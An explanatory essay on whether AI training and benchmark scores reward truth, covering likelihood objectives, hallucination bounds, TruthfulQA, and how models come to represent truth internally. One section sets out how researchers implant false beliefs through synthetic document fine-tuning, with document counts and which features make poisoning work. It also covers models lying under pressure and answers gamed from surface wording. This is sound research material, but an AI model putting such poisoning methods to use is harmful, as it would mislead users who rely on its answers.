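# Whether the training and evaluation of AI systems require truth

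## What it means for an objective to require truth

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to write by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score, and they use other scores to compare the finished model with others. An objective is any quantity that training pushes up or down, or that an evaluation reports. People often ask these systems factual questions, so it matters whether the facts themselves affect the objectives, and how.

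### The training stages and their scores

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. Developers run the model over a corpus, a very large body of text, and at each position adjust the parameters so that the token which really comes next becomes a little more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

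where θ stands for the parameters, D for the corpus, $x_t$ for the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. In words: average, over the texts in the corpus, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the writer actually wrote. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, a point that OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same likelihood score to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, usually called demonstrations. The score now covers only the response tokens. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage adds little raw ability and mostly shapes how the model responds.

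Reinforcement learning attaches the score to something else. The model writes its own responses, a grader gives each one a number R, and training raises the average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

The model generates the x in this formula, whereas in pretraining x came from the corpus, so this is the first stage at which anyone grades the model's own assertions. Researchers call the model here a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

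Rewards come mainly from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then use its predictions as the reward when training the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these steps. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks the response against an answer key, a set of tests or the rules of proof. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose RLVR because a program could check responses to every prompt in their training set, so they could avoid using a reward model and the noise it introduces. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training.

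*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current training process from start to finish. The team pretrained its largest model, with roughly 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens, then "mid-trained" it on about 1.9 trillion more, using the same objective and more carefully curated text. It then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention (declining to answer, or saying it does not know). The team merged the five into one model and only then ran supervised fine-tuning, to close the gaps that testing had revealed. Other developers order the stages differently.

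Evaluation shapes models as well as measuring them. Developers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the scores to decide what to do next. The K2 Team chose its mix of pretraining text based on the benchmark scores it predicted for that mix at full scale. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers generally do in effect optimise benchmark scores through their choice of data, architectures and algorithms. A scoring rule can therefore determine which model the public gets, even if it is never used to update a model's parameters.

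### Truth and its near relatives

A statement has factual correspondence when the world is as the statement describes it. "Her birthday is 14 March" has it if her birthday is 14 March, regardless of who says so or what evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea to Aristotle and quotes Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact". In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned toward the correspondence theory and 24.8% toward a deflationary theory, on which for "snow is white" to be true is just for snow to be white. The dispute makes no practical difference for birthdays, since the statement is true in the same circumstances under both theories. It would matter more for moral claims, because some philosophers deny that there are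 moral facts for them to correspond to.

Several other properties often accompany factual correspondence, and a grader can easily reward one of them in its place.

Plausibility is how likely or convincing a statement looks to a model or a reader. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) points out that improbable things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery. Falsehoods can also become probable. If a corpus repeated often enough that the capital of France is Berlin, a model trained on it would give "Berlin" a high probability, and the training would have worked as designed.

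A belief can be false even if it fits everything else its holder believes, and a fact can hold even if nobody believes it. Philosophers who define truth as coherence among beliefs tend to deny that such cases are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the facts would then largely depend on what people believe.

Agreement with a source is different again. An accurate summary of a mistaken obituary agrees with its source and is false. The difference has led to two definitions of hallucination, the usual word for a model's inventions. Kalai and colleagues mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, and the word has that sense here. A common alternative counts any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt, so that the summary of the mistaken obituary would escape the charge, while a true remark with no source behind it would not. If all the training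 text were correct, every factual error would count as a hallucination on both definitions, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues noted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post. Their opening example is a small one. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, in day-month form and only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. (The paper goes on to a statistical account of why text prediction leads to errors like these.)

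In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it gives the actual value, and honest if it reports what the system believes, meaning the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. They prove that under suitable conditions, truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. A system below that level can give an honest answer that is wrong, or misreport what it believes and happen to be right.

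In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally, then pressure the model to assert something else. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and the audience would take it as true, and they count a belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. The method works only if the model has a stable belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "bullshit" for a separate case, in which the speaker does not care what the facts are.

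Calibration is agreement between the probabilities given to statements and how often those statements prove true, so it is a property of many statements taken together. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance, and likewise for every other figure she uses. Forecasts can be calibrated without being informative. A forecaster who gave the long-run average chance of rain every day would be calibrated, but her forecasts would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet. Similarly, a model that gave each of the 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday would be well calibrated, but its answer would provide no information about the stranger.

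### Changing the fact

True answers are often also plausible, popular and well sourced, so their high scores do not show that they were rewarded for being true. A thought experiment can better test whether a score depends on truth. Given a question, an answer and a grader (a person, a reward model, a program or another language model), we ask whether the answer would score differently if the relevant fact had been different. The answer stays the same, word for word, but everything that depends on the fact changes with it, including whatever information the grader holds.

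In symbols, let $I(y)$ be the information that reaches the grader when the fact is y, and let $s(a, I)$ be the score of answer a. Choose an a that is true if the fact is y and false if it is y′. The score is truth-dependent for that question if

$$s(a, I(y)) \neq s(a, I(y'))$$

To test whether an objective requires truth in arithmetic, one has to vary the question rather than the fact, because 7 × 8 could not have equaled anything but 56. One can change the question to 7 × 9 and check whether the answer "56" still gets the same mark.

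The test resembles an earlier one in Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the truth, meaning that they would not hold it in reasonably similar situations where it was false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Philosophical Explanations* explains that a belief that is true by accident fails because the person would have held it even if it were false. The test here applies to a score instead of a belief. A grader that marks a right answer right still fails if it would have given the same mark had the answer been wrong.

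The grader's information must be allowed to change, because no grader observes the world directly. Friedl and colleagues show this with a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. But sunshine affects the measurements, so a grader can infer something about it from them. The best a grader can do is reward the answer it finds most probable on its own evidence. The example also includes a wind gauge that jams and shows "no wind" from then on. During a gale, a grader would give "no wind" full marks if it had only that gauge to go by, but not if it also had readings from a second station.

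Truth can therefore enter a score only through some channel: a corpus, a rater's knowledge, an answer key, a page retrieved by a search, or an observed outcome. People can find out whether a belief is true without directly comparing it with reality. For example, a person can learn that a glass holds water by tasting it, or by asking someone reliable, without a chemical analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point in reply to an old objection to the correspondence theory, which says that if truth were correspondence, nobody could know anything, because people cannot step outside their own minds to compare their thoughts with reality. A grader likewise needs a channel that varies with the fact, and the practical question is how dependably the channel does so.

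That leaves three cases. In the first, the fact has no effect on the score, as with a reward for good grammar or a reward from a rater who does not know the answer and cannot look it up. In the second, which is more common, the fact affects the score through a fallible stand-in such as an answer key, and a false answer can earn full marks wherever the stand-in is wrong. In the third, no false answer can earn full marks because the check itself determines the correct answer, as when a computer works out a multiplication and compares the result. Such a check may still reject a true answer, for instance one in a format that the program cannot parse. The same grader can also fall under different cases for different questions. For example, an answer key may be dependable on national capitals and poor on the birthdays of minor officials.

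### One birthday under each kind of score

Imagine a county surveyor named Edith Marlow, whose date of birth has appeared in print once, in a local obituary that gives it as 14 March 1931. A user asks a model when she was born, and it answers "14 March 1931". Now suppose she had been born on 2 June instead.

Suppose a woman was born on 14 March, and a language model is trained with the likelihood objective on a newspaper obituary that gives this date. If she had been born on 2 June, the obituary would presumably have said so, and "14 March" would have scored worse as a continuation at that point in the text. Her birthday affects the score only through what the journalist wrote and the newspaper printed. If the newspaper had misprinted the date, the model would have been trained to predict the misprint. If no text in the corpus had mentioned her birthday, changing it to June would have changed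 neither the corpus nor the objective.

When training uses human preferences, a rater might be shown two replies to a question about the surveyor's birthday, one giving "14 March 1931" and the other admitting to not knowing. If the rater finds the surveyor's obituary, the choice will depend on the date in it. A rater too hurried to look for it sees the same two replies whatever the true date is, so that date can't affect the choice. The reward model learns from these choices, so the true date can influence it only through the raters who checked.

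If an answer key were compiled from an obituary, changing the date in the obituary would change the key, and the model's answer would no longer be marked correct. The key would also copy any misprint of the date, so the correct date would be marked wrong.

If the user wants a whole biography, a checking program can split the text into separate claims and search the web for each. The mark for the birthday then depends on which page the search returns. If that page is about a different Edith Marlow, the mark would depend on the wrong woman's birthday.

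A model can also attach a probability to its answer, such as 60% for a birthday of 14 March. A scoring rule then compares that probability with whether the date matches the answer key. The score still depends on the fact through the key, but the stated confidence now determines how much the model can gain or lose. Under a fixed rule, "I don't know" earns the same score whatever the person's birthday was, so OpenAI counts abstentions separately from accurate answers and errors.

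On a benchmark, Edith Marlow's birthday may be one question among thousands, and the total score may help a company decide which model to release. If the answer key has the wrong date, the total score includes that mistake. A program cannot rule out the mistake by calculation, as it could for a multiplication problem, because her birthday cannot be calculated from her name and the key has to rely on someone's record of it.

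## Next-word prediction: what the likelihood objective rewards

### The loss and its minimum

Pretraining raises the average log-probability that a model gives to real text. Researchers usually reverse the sign, which turns the objective into a loss to bring down, and call it cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here p is the distribution that the text comes from, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text x. A standard identity splits the loss in two:

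$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

The first part, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's distribution equals that of the text and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the text's distribution exactly. Neither part has a term for whether x is true, so this includes reproducing falsehoods in the proportions in which people wrote them.

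Suppose that a corpus returns many times to one point, always in a sentence with two possible endings, and that 70% of the sentences end falsely. A predictor that gives the false ending 0.7 and the true one 0.3 has an average loss of

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)\approx 0.61$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Another predictor gives the truth 0.9. Its loss is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.1+0.3\ln 0.9)\approx 1.64$$

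so training would push it toward the first predictor, away from the truth. Both losses would stay where they are if the fact had been the other way round but people had written the same sentences.

The example leaves out context. If all the false sentences came from gossip forums and all the true ones from encyclopedias, a model that could identify the kind of source from the preceding text would predict nearly every ending and bring its loss close to zero. To do that, it would have to learn both answers and which kind of source gives each. The loss would still not indicate which answer was true.

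The logarithm also makes the loss a poor guide to accuracy. In Lopez-Paz's example of a question with two answers, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 has a loss of 0.67 nats, and one that gives it 0.49 has a loss of 0.71, although only the first would pick the right answer. A model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. A model's loss can therefore rise even as it gets more answers right, if it corrects a few answers that it had narrowly wrong and becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. The loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives to something in the text approaches zero, so a good predictor has to give some probability to every falsehood that people write.

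### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues prove that cleaning the corpus would not solve the problem, at least for a model fresh from pretraining. They assume a training distribution that contains no errors and derive a lower limit on how often a well-trained predictor will still write something false.

In this analysis, the plausible texts form a finite set, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution gives the errors no probability, so p(E) = 0. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it writes a text from E.

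Next they set up a classification problem, which they call "is it valid" (IIV). A coin toss decides each example. Heads gives a text from the training distribution, and tails gives an error picked uniformly from E. The task is to say which kind it is. Any language model can serve as a classifier here without further training: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error if not. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong. Then

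$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts from T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. In one, the classifier accepts an error, which means the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents the same text with a probability of 1/(2|E|), so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test presents it.

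The classifier can also make the mistake of rejecting a valid text because its probability is at or below the threshold. Let B be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. Training text falls in B with probability p(B), which is twice the rate of this mistake, since the test draws on training text half the time. The model generates texts from B with the same probability, to within δ. Valid texts in B can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of its output in B must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

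For a birthday missing from the training sample, one of the 365 possible dates is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one, and is wrong on half of its examples. The bound on the model's error rate is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

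The bound has force only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so. Multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale so that everything sums to one again. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

$$\left|\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}=\delta$$

If δ were not zero, raising or lowering all the high probabilities together would reduce the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. Having δ = 0 is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every string the same probability would meet it without having learned any language.

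The size of $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to new words, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. For facts like birthdays, the paper links the error rate to singletons, which are questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

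This claim concerns facts that are missing from the corpus, and does not imply that models forget what they have read only once. It relies on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a corpus is full of people who appear in a single obituary, it is probably a small sample of a much larger population. A model might well get Edith Marlow's birthday right, since it appears once in the corpus, but make errors about her neighbours whose obituaries are not there. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear repeatedly.

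The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate sr:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question c and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second shrinks slowly as N grows. With a million examples it is nearly 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8%, even if δ is zero. With a billion examples the second correction is half a point, and the guaranteed minimum rises to about 19%. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate hardly exceeds the singleton rate, so in this setting 20% is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated predictor can achieve.

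The setting is stylised. Each question has a single right answer, which is drawn at random, independently of the others, and can be written in only one way. Users are assumed to ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, though they expect more errors where it fails. The bound also depends on |V|/|E|, the ratio of acceptable answers to plausible wrong ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays, but for an open question with equal numbers of each, the bound would be uninformative.

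Singletons do not account for every hallucination. Invented references have been a prominent kind, even though most references appear in several places because authors publicise their work. The paper suggests that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does, in which case the error comes from a poor model rather than missing data. Its clearest example of a poor model is the old trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. Over the two sentences, it must therefore choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

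The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so a model that gave it to every question would make no errors. This does not contradict the bound, because such a model would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text. Its δ would be close to one, and the bound would then require no errors. A calibrated predictor has to abstain about as often as the writers in its corpus did. Adding more abstentions to the corpus would not fix this, because people write "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, and the model may lack answers in different cases. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a finished assistant should be badly calibrated in this sense and that later training can make it so, although they also argue that accuracy-based benchmarks work against this.

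### Falsehoods copied from people

Real corpora contain errors, and some of them are widely repeated. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes a benchmark released in 2021 to test for these. It has 817 questions that tempt people to answer with a misconception, superstition or legend. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The right answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the tempting wrong answer is that watermelons grow in your stomach. The paper calls such wrong answers imitative falsehoods because a model can learn them by imitating what people write.

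Larger models did worse, as the 70% example would suggest, because a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting the mistakes in it. Lin and colleagues concluded that scaling models up was less promising for improving truthfulness than fine-tuning them on an objective other than imitating web text.

The 2021 trend held for GPT-3 and its contemporaries, but it is not a general property of next-word prediction. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reported that by January 2025 the highest scores generally went to the most capable models. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (since superseded), was probably close to human performance. Even models with no training beyond pretraining seemed to improve with size, although Evans, Chua and Lin were unsure how far this held for answers written without examples in the prompt. These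 models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training accounts for much of the improvement.

Newer scores are harder to interpret, because a model can guess some correct answers from the wording of the options alone. Many people ran the benchmark as a multiple-choice test in which several wrong options paraphrased one another. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's developers responded with a two-option version. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old one, which the developers took as a sign that models had not been relying on the wording of the options.

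In the two-option version of TruthfulQA, too, the wording of an answer often reveals whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It identified the correct answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 50% for guessing. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. The researchers acknowledge that the right answer to a question about a myth is often negative. But when they wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer contained the negations and hedges, the classifier got every one wrong. A second classifier, built on the internal representations of a small Llama model, also relied heavily on wording. It got 26.7% of the new pairs right after training on the full benchmark,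 and 45.0% after training on a version without the pairs whose wording most revealed the answer.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers can test what a model learns from false text through next-word prediction by generating the text themselves. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and papers from an imaginary world in which a false claim is true, and the researchers then train a model on them with the ordinary next-token loss.

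*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this for 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Each fact had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts to stop the model from bringing up the claim everywhere. The claims ranged from plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025) to technical (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air) to egregiously false (gravity follows an inverse cube law). In the paper's definition, a model believes a claim to the extent that it acts on the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does genuine knowledge.

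By those measures the method often worked. The researchers taught one model that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, and tested whether it would use that temperature in code for a smart oven and in an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. For most kinds of fact, models kept asserting the false claim when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also kept asserting it through four rounds of argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens to think critically hardly changed its answers.

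False answers usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, compared with the trillions in a full pretraining run. The documents' apparent authority had almost no effect when Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite famous institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. Stating the false claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered far more than making them realistic.

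Training did not instil every falsehood. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage. The probability that the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully training instilled it, explaining close to 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Earlier learning can therefore limit the effect of new text, which counts against the idea that prediction merely tallies the most frequent claim. But that earlier learning also came from text, and its effect was weakest where the model had read little or nothing that contradicted the false claim.

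These experiments fine-tuned finished chat models on concentrated data about one claim, which differs from pretraining on a corpus where the same claim is scattered. Belief is also difficult to measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post describing a partial replication of earlier work with the method, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies more than crisp, checkable beliefs, and that finding good metrics is the core problem. In the gravity example, whether the model appears to believe the claim depends on which question one asks.

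In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that presented a claim and flagged it as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. This happened with every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. It also happened when the documents labelled the claim as fiction. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal in sprinting. When a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win a race between them, the trained models predicted that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin", according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Specific corrections, such as naming the man who really won the medal, lowered the average belief rate across six claims, but only to 39.9%.

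Cross-entropy alone does not explain this, because a model that minimised the loss would predict the warnings as accurately as the claims they refer to, and nothing in the loss favours dropping the word "not". Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data. They found that models can learn a solution that includes the negation, but that it is unstable and further training undoes it. So even if a corpus labelled every falsehood as false, a model trained on it could still assert some of them.

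*Believe It or Not* needed a separate training run to implant each claim. The later *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) instead describes a single run on documents about many false facts, with each document beginning with its fact inside a tag. The aim was to let a user put any claim in the tag and have the model treat it like something learned in pretraining. The model came close to the results of separate runs on some tests and fell short on others, and belief kept rising with the number of facts in the training set.

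### Likelihood against invariance

Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, concludes from the examples of the lottery winner and the much-repeated falsehood that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. He calls using likelihood as a proxy for truth a category error. He proposes invariance as a sign of truth instead, an idea he takes mainly from Nozick's later book *Invariances* (2001). On that account, an objective fact stays the same under every admissible change of perspective. For example, observers moving relative to each other can measure different lengths for the same object, but they agree on the space-time interval between two events.

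For ordinary claims, changing perspective means changing sources. Someone who heard on every radio broadcast that the capital of France is Berlin, but learned from newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers that it is Paris, would dismiss the broadcasts as error or propaganda. A claim can be highly probable in one distribution, such as radio broadcasts, without being invariant across several.

In machine learning, Lopez-Paz and others had already turned this into a training objective, invariant risk minimization. It takes data from several environments e and looks for a representation φ of the input on which one and the same predictor w is the best possible in all of them:

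$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{for all } e$$

where $R^e$ is the prediction error in environment e. His example has a quantity Y with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$. The cause varies with variance e², Y equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance e², and $X_2$ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both is

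$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{e^2+1}X_1+\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}X_2$$

and its weights change with the environment. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is always just $X_1$. Take e = 3. Using both inputs gives a mean squared error of 0.9, against 9 for the cause alone, so anyone minimising error would use both. Carry the same weights into an environment with e = 0.1 and their error is 0.81, against 0.01 for the cause alone.

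Lopez-Paz sketches, but does not test, a procedure for language models to use when answering a question. The model lists perspectives that might change the answer, answers from each, and then extracts whatever the answers have in common. Given a list of symptoms, for example, it might answer as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should abstain.

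The case against likelihood is weaker than it appears. A particular person's lottery win is improbable beforehand, but a model that has read the announcement can give the winner's name a high probability. The true statement is improbable only while the evidence is missing. Lopez-Paz writes that "Paris is the capital of France" is "probable because it is true", which concedes that likelihood often carries information about truth. Prediction can also favour some truths over falsehoods because of how true statements fit together. His argument does establish that a high probability doesn't guarantee truth, and the implanted facts support this.

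Invariance also has problems, several of which Lopez-Paz raises himself. In experiments, invariant risk minimization showed little advantage over ordinary error minimisation. Nobody has a general rule for choosing which changes of perspective are admissible, and Nozick thought scientists could only work it out as they went along. A defender of scale could reply that enough data would cover every correlation in every environment, so a model would need no separate principle, but Lopez-Paz answers that the world keeps producing new environments.

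Another difficulty in the regression example is that the invariant predictor discards $X_2$, which is an effect of Y in the way that an obituary is an effect of someone's birth. Almost everything a language model could know about a birthday comes from effects like these, in records people made afterwards. A rule that discarded evidence whenever its reliability varied from place to place would leave very little of it.

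Sources can also agree consistently and be wrong, as when ten websites copy a misprint from one obituary. Perspectives played by a single model all draw on the same training, so comparing them can reveal an answer that depends on how the question is framed but not, as Lopez-Paz says, an error shared by the whole corpus. The cake model, for example, gave its false temperature in both recipes and answers to safety questions, and would probably have given it when playing any imagined expert too. Lopez-Paz suggests bringing in other models, retrieved documents or experiments. These help to the extent that their results would have been different if the fact had been different.

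The procedure looks more useful for facts that the model never learned. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a check for a common core would have found none, and the model would have abstained. For Edith Marlow, the obituary is the only source, and a model that had memorised it would repeat its date from every perspective, even if that date was a misprint.

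## How predicting text can lead a model to represent truth

False statements tend to appear together in a training corpus, as do true ones. A website that blames vaccines for cancer may well go on to call the moon landing a hoax, while an encyclopedia article with one correct date probably has others. A model that could distinguish these kinds of text would predict the rest of each more accurately. Recognising truth could therefore lower the loss, even though next-word prediction does not reward truth directly and no one has labelled any sentence as true.

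### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of this idea. It treats the training text as the work of many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, each with its own beliefs and style. No agent is right about everything, so a model cannot learn what is true by following a single source. But reliable agents resemble one another, perhaps in their formality or in the familiar facts they get right, and a model can group them into a "truthful persona". Given a prompt, the model infers which persona probably wrote it and continues as that persona would.

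They tested this by training small transformers (the standard type of network behind language models) on arithmetic. Each equation came with the name of the agent who wrote it, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, while some agents used it for subtraction. In one corpus, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In another, each agent used the true meanings of different operators, so no group of agents was generally truthful.

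The researchers then tested each model on an operator that some agents had never used in training. When the training data included a truthful group, the model used the operator's true meaning when writing as an agent who had been truthful about everything else. Without that group, it mostly used the false meaning when writing as the same agent, because the most similar agent in the training data did.

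The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Joshi and colleagues gave questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, to an early chat model called Alpaca. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using the model's internal state after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. The researchers thought the classifier was probably picking up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. They also acknowledged that it is hard to conclude that the model has learned the concept of truth without knowing which features define the persona.

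### Truth as a latent variable

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the persona idea by leaving out style. Its "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones.

In their artificial corpus, every training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each example, a hidden coin toss T comes up "true" with probability ρ. If T is true, both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator picks both at random from the set of all attributes. The examples contain no source names or differences in tone, so a model can infer T only by checking whether y is the correct attribute for x.

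T is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that shapes the data without appearing in it. Inferring it pays off at the last token. A model that knows every correct attribute but ignores T has to hedge on every example, giving g(x′) a probability of about ρ. A model that has worked out T can be nearly certain of g(x′) after a true statement and spread its probability widely after a false one. When the number of possible attributes is very large, the saving in cross-entropy on that token is

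$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{without }T}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{with }T}=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This comes to 0.69 nats if half of the examples are true, and only 0.056 if 99% are.

Even the smaller improvement in prediction was enough to lead a model to represent truth. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a corpus with 512 subjects in which 99% of the examples were true. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even when the first statement was false. A flat boundary could separate its internal states for true and false examples only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began giving the correct attribute a lower probability after a false statement.

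The researchers also worked out how a simplified version of the network does this:

1. The subject x retrieves its memorised attribute, which the network adds to its internal state.
2. The network subtracts the attribute y that it actually read. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. If they differ, both remain and the vector is longer.
3. A normalisation step, standard in transformers, rescales every vector to the same length. This magnifies what is left of the shorter vector, including the prediction for x′, so the model becomes more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

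Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same stages when the researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. In Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, the internal states for true and false sentences could already be told apart with over 95% accuracy. When a statement about which language someone speaks followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, the model gave the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower. The model might only have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers, but shifting its internal states from the average for false sentences toward the average for true ones tended to make the right answer more probable again. This suggests that the separation plays some part in the effect.

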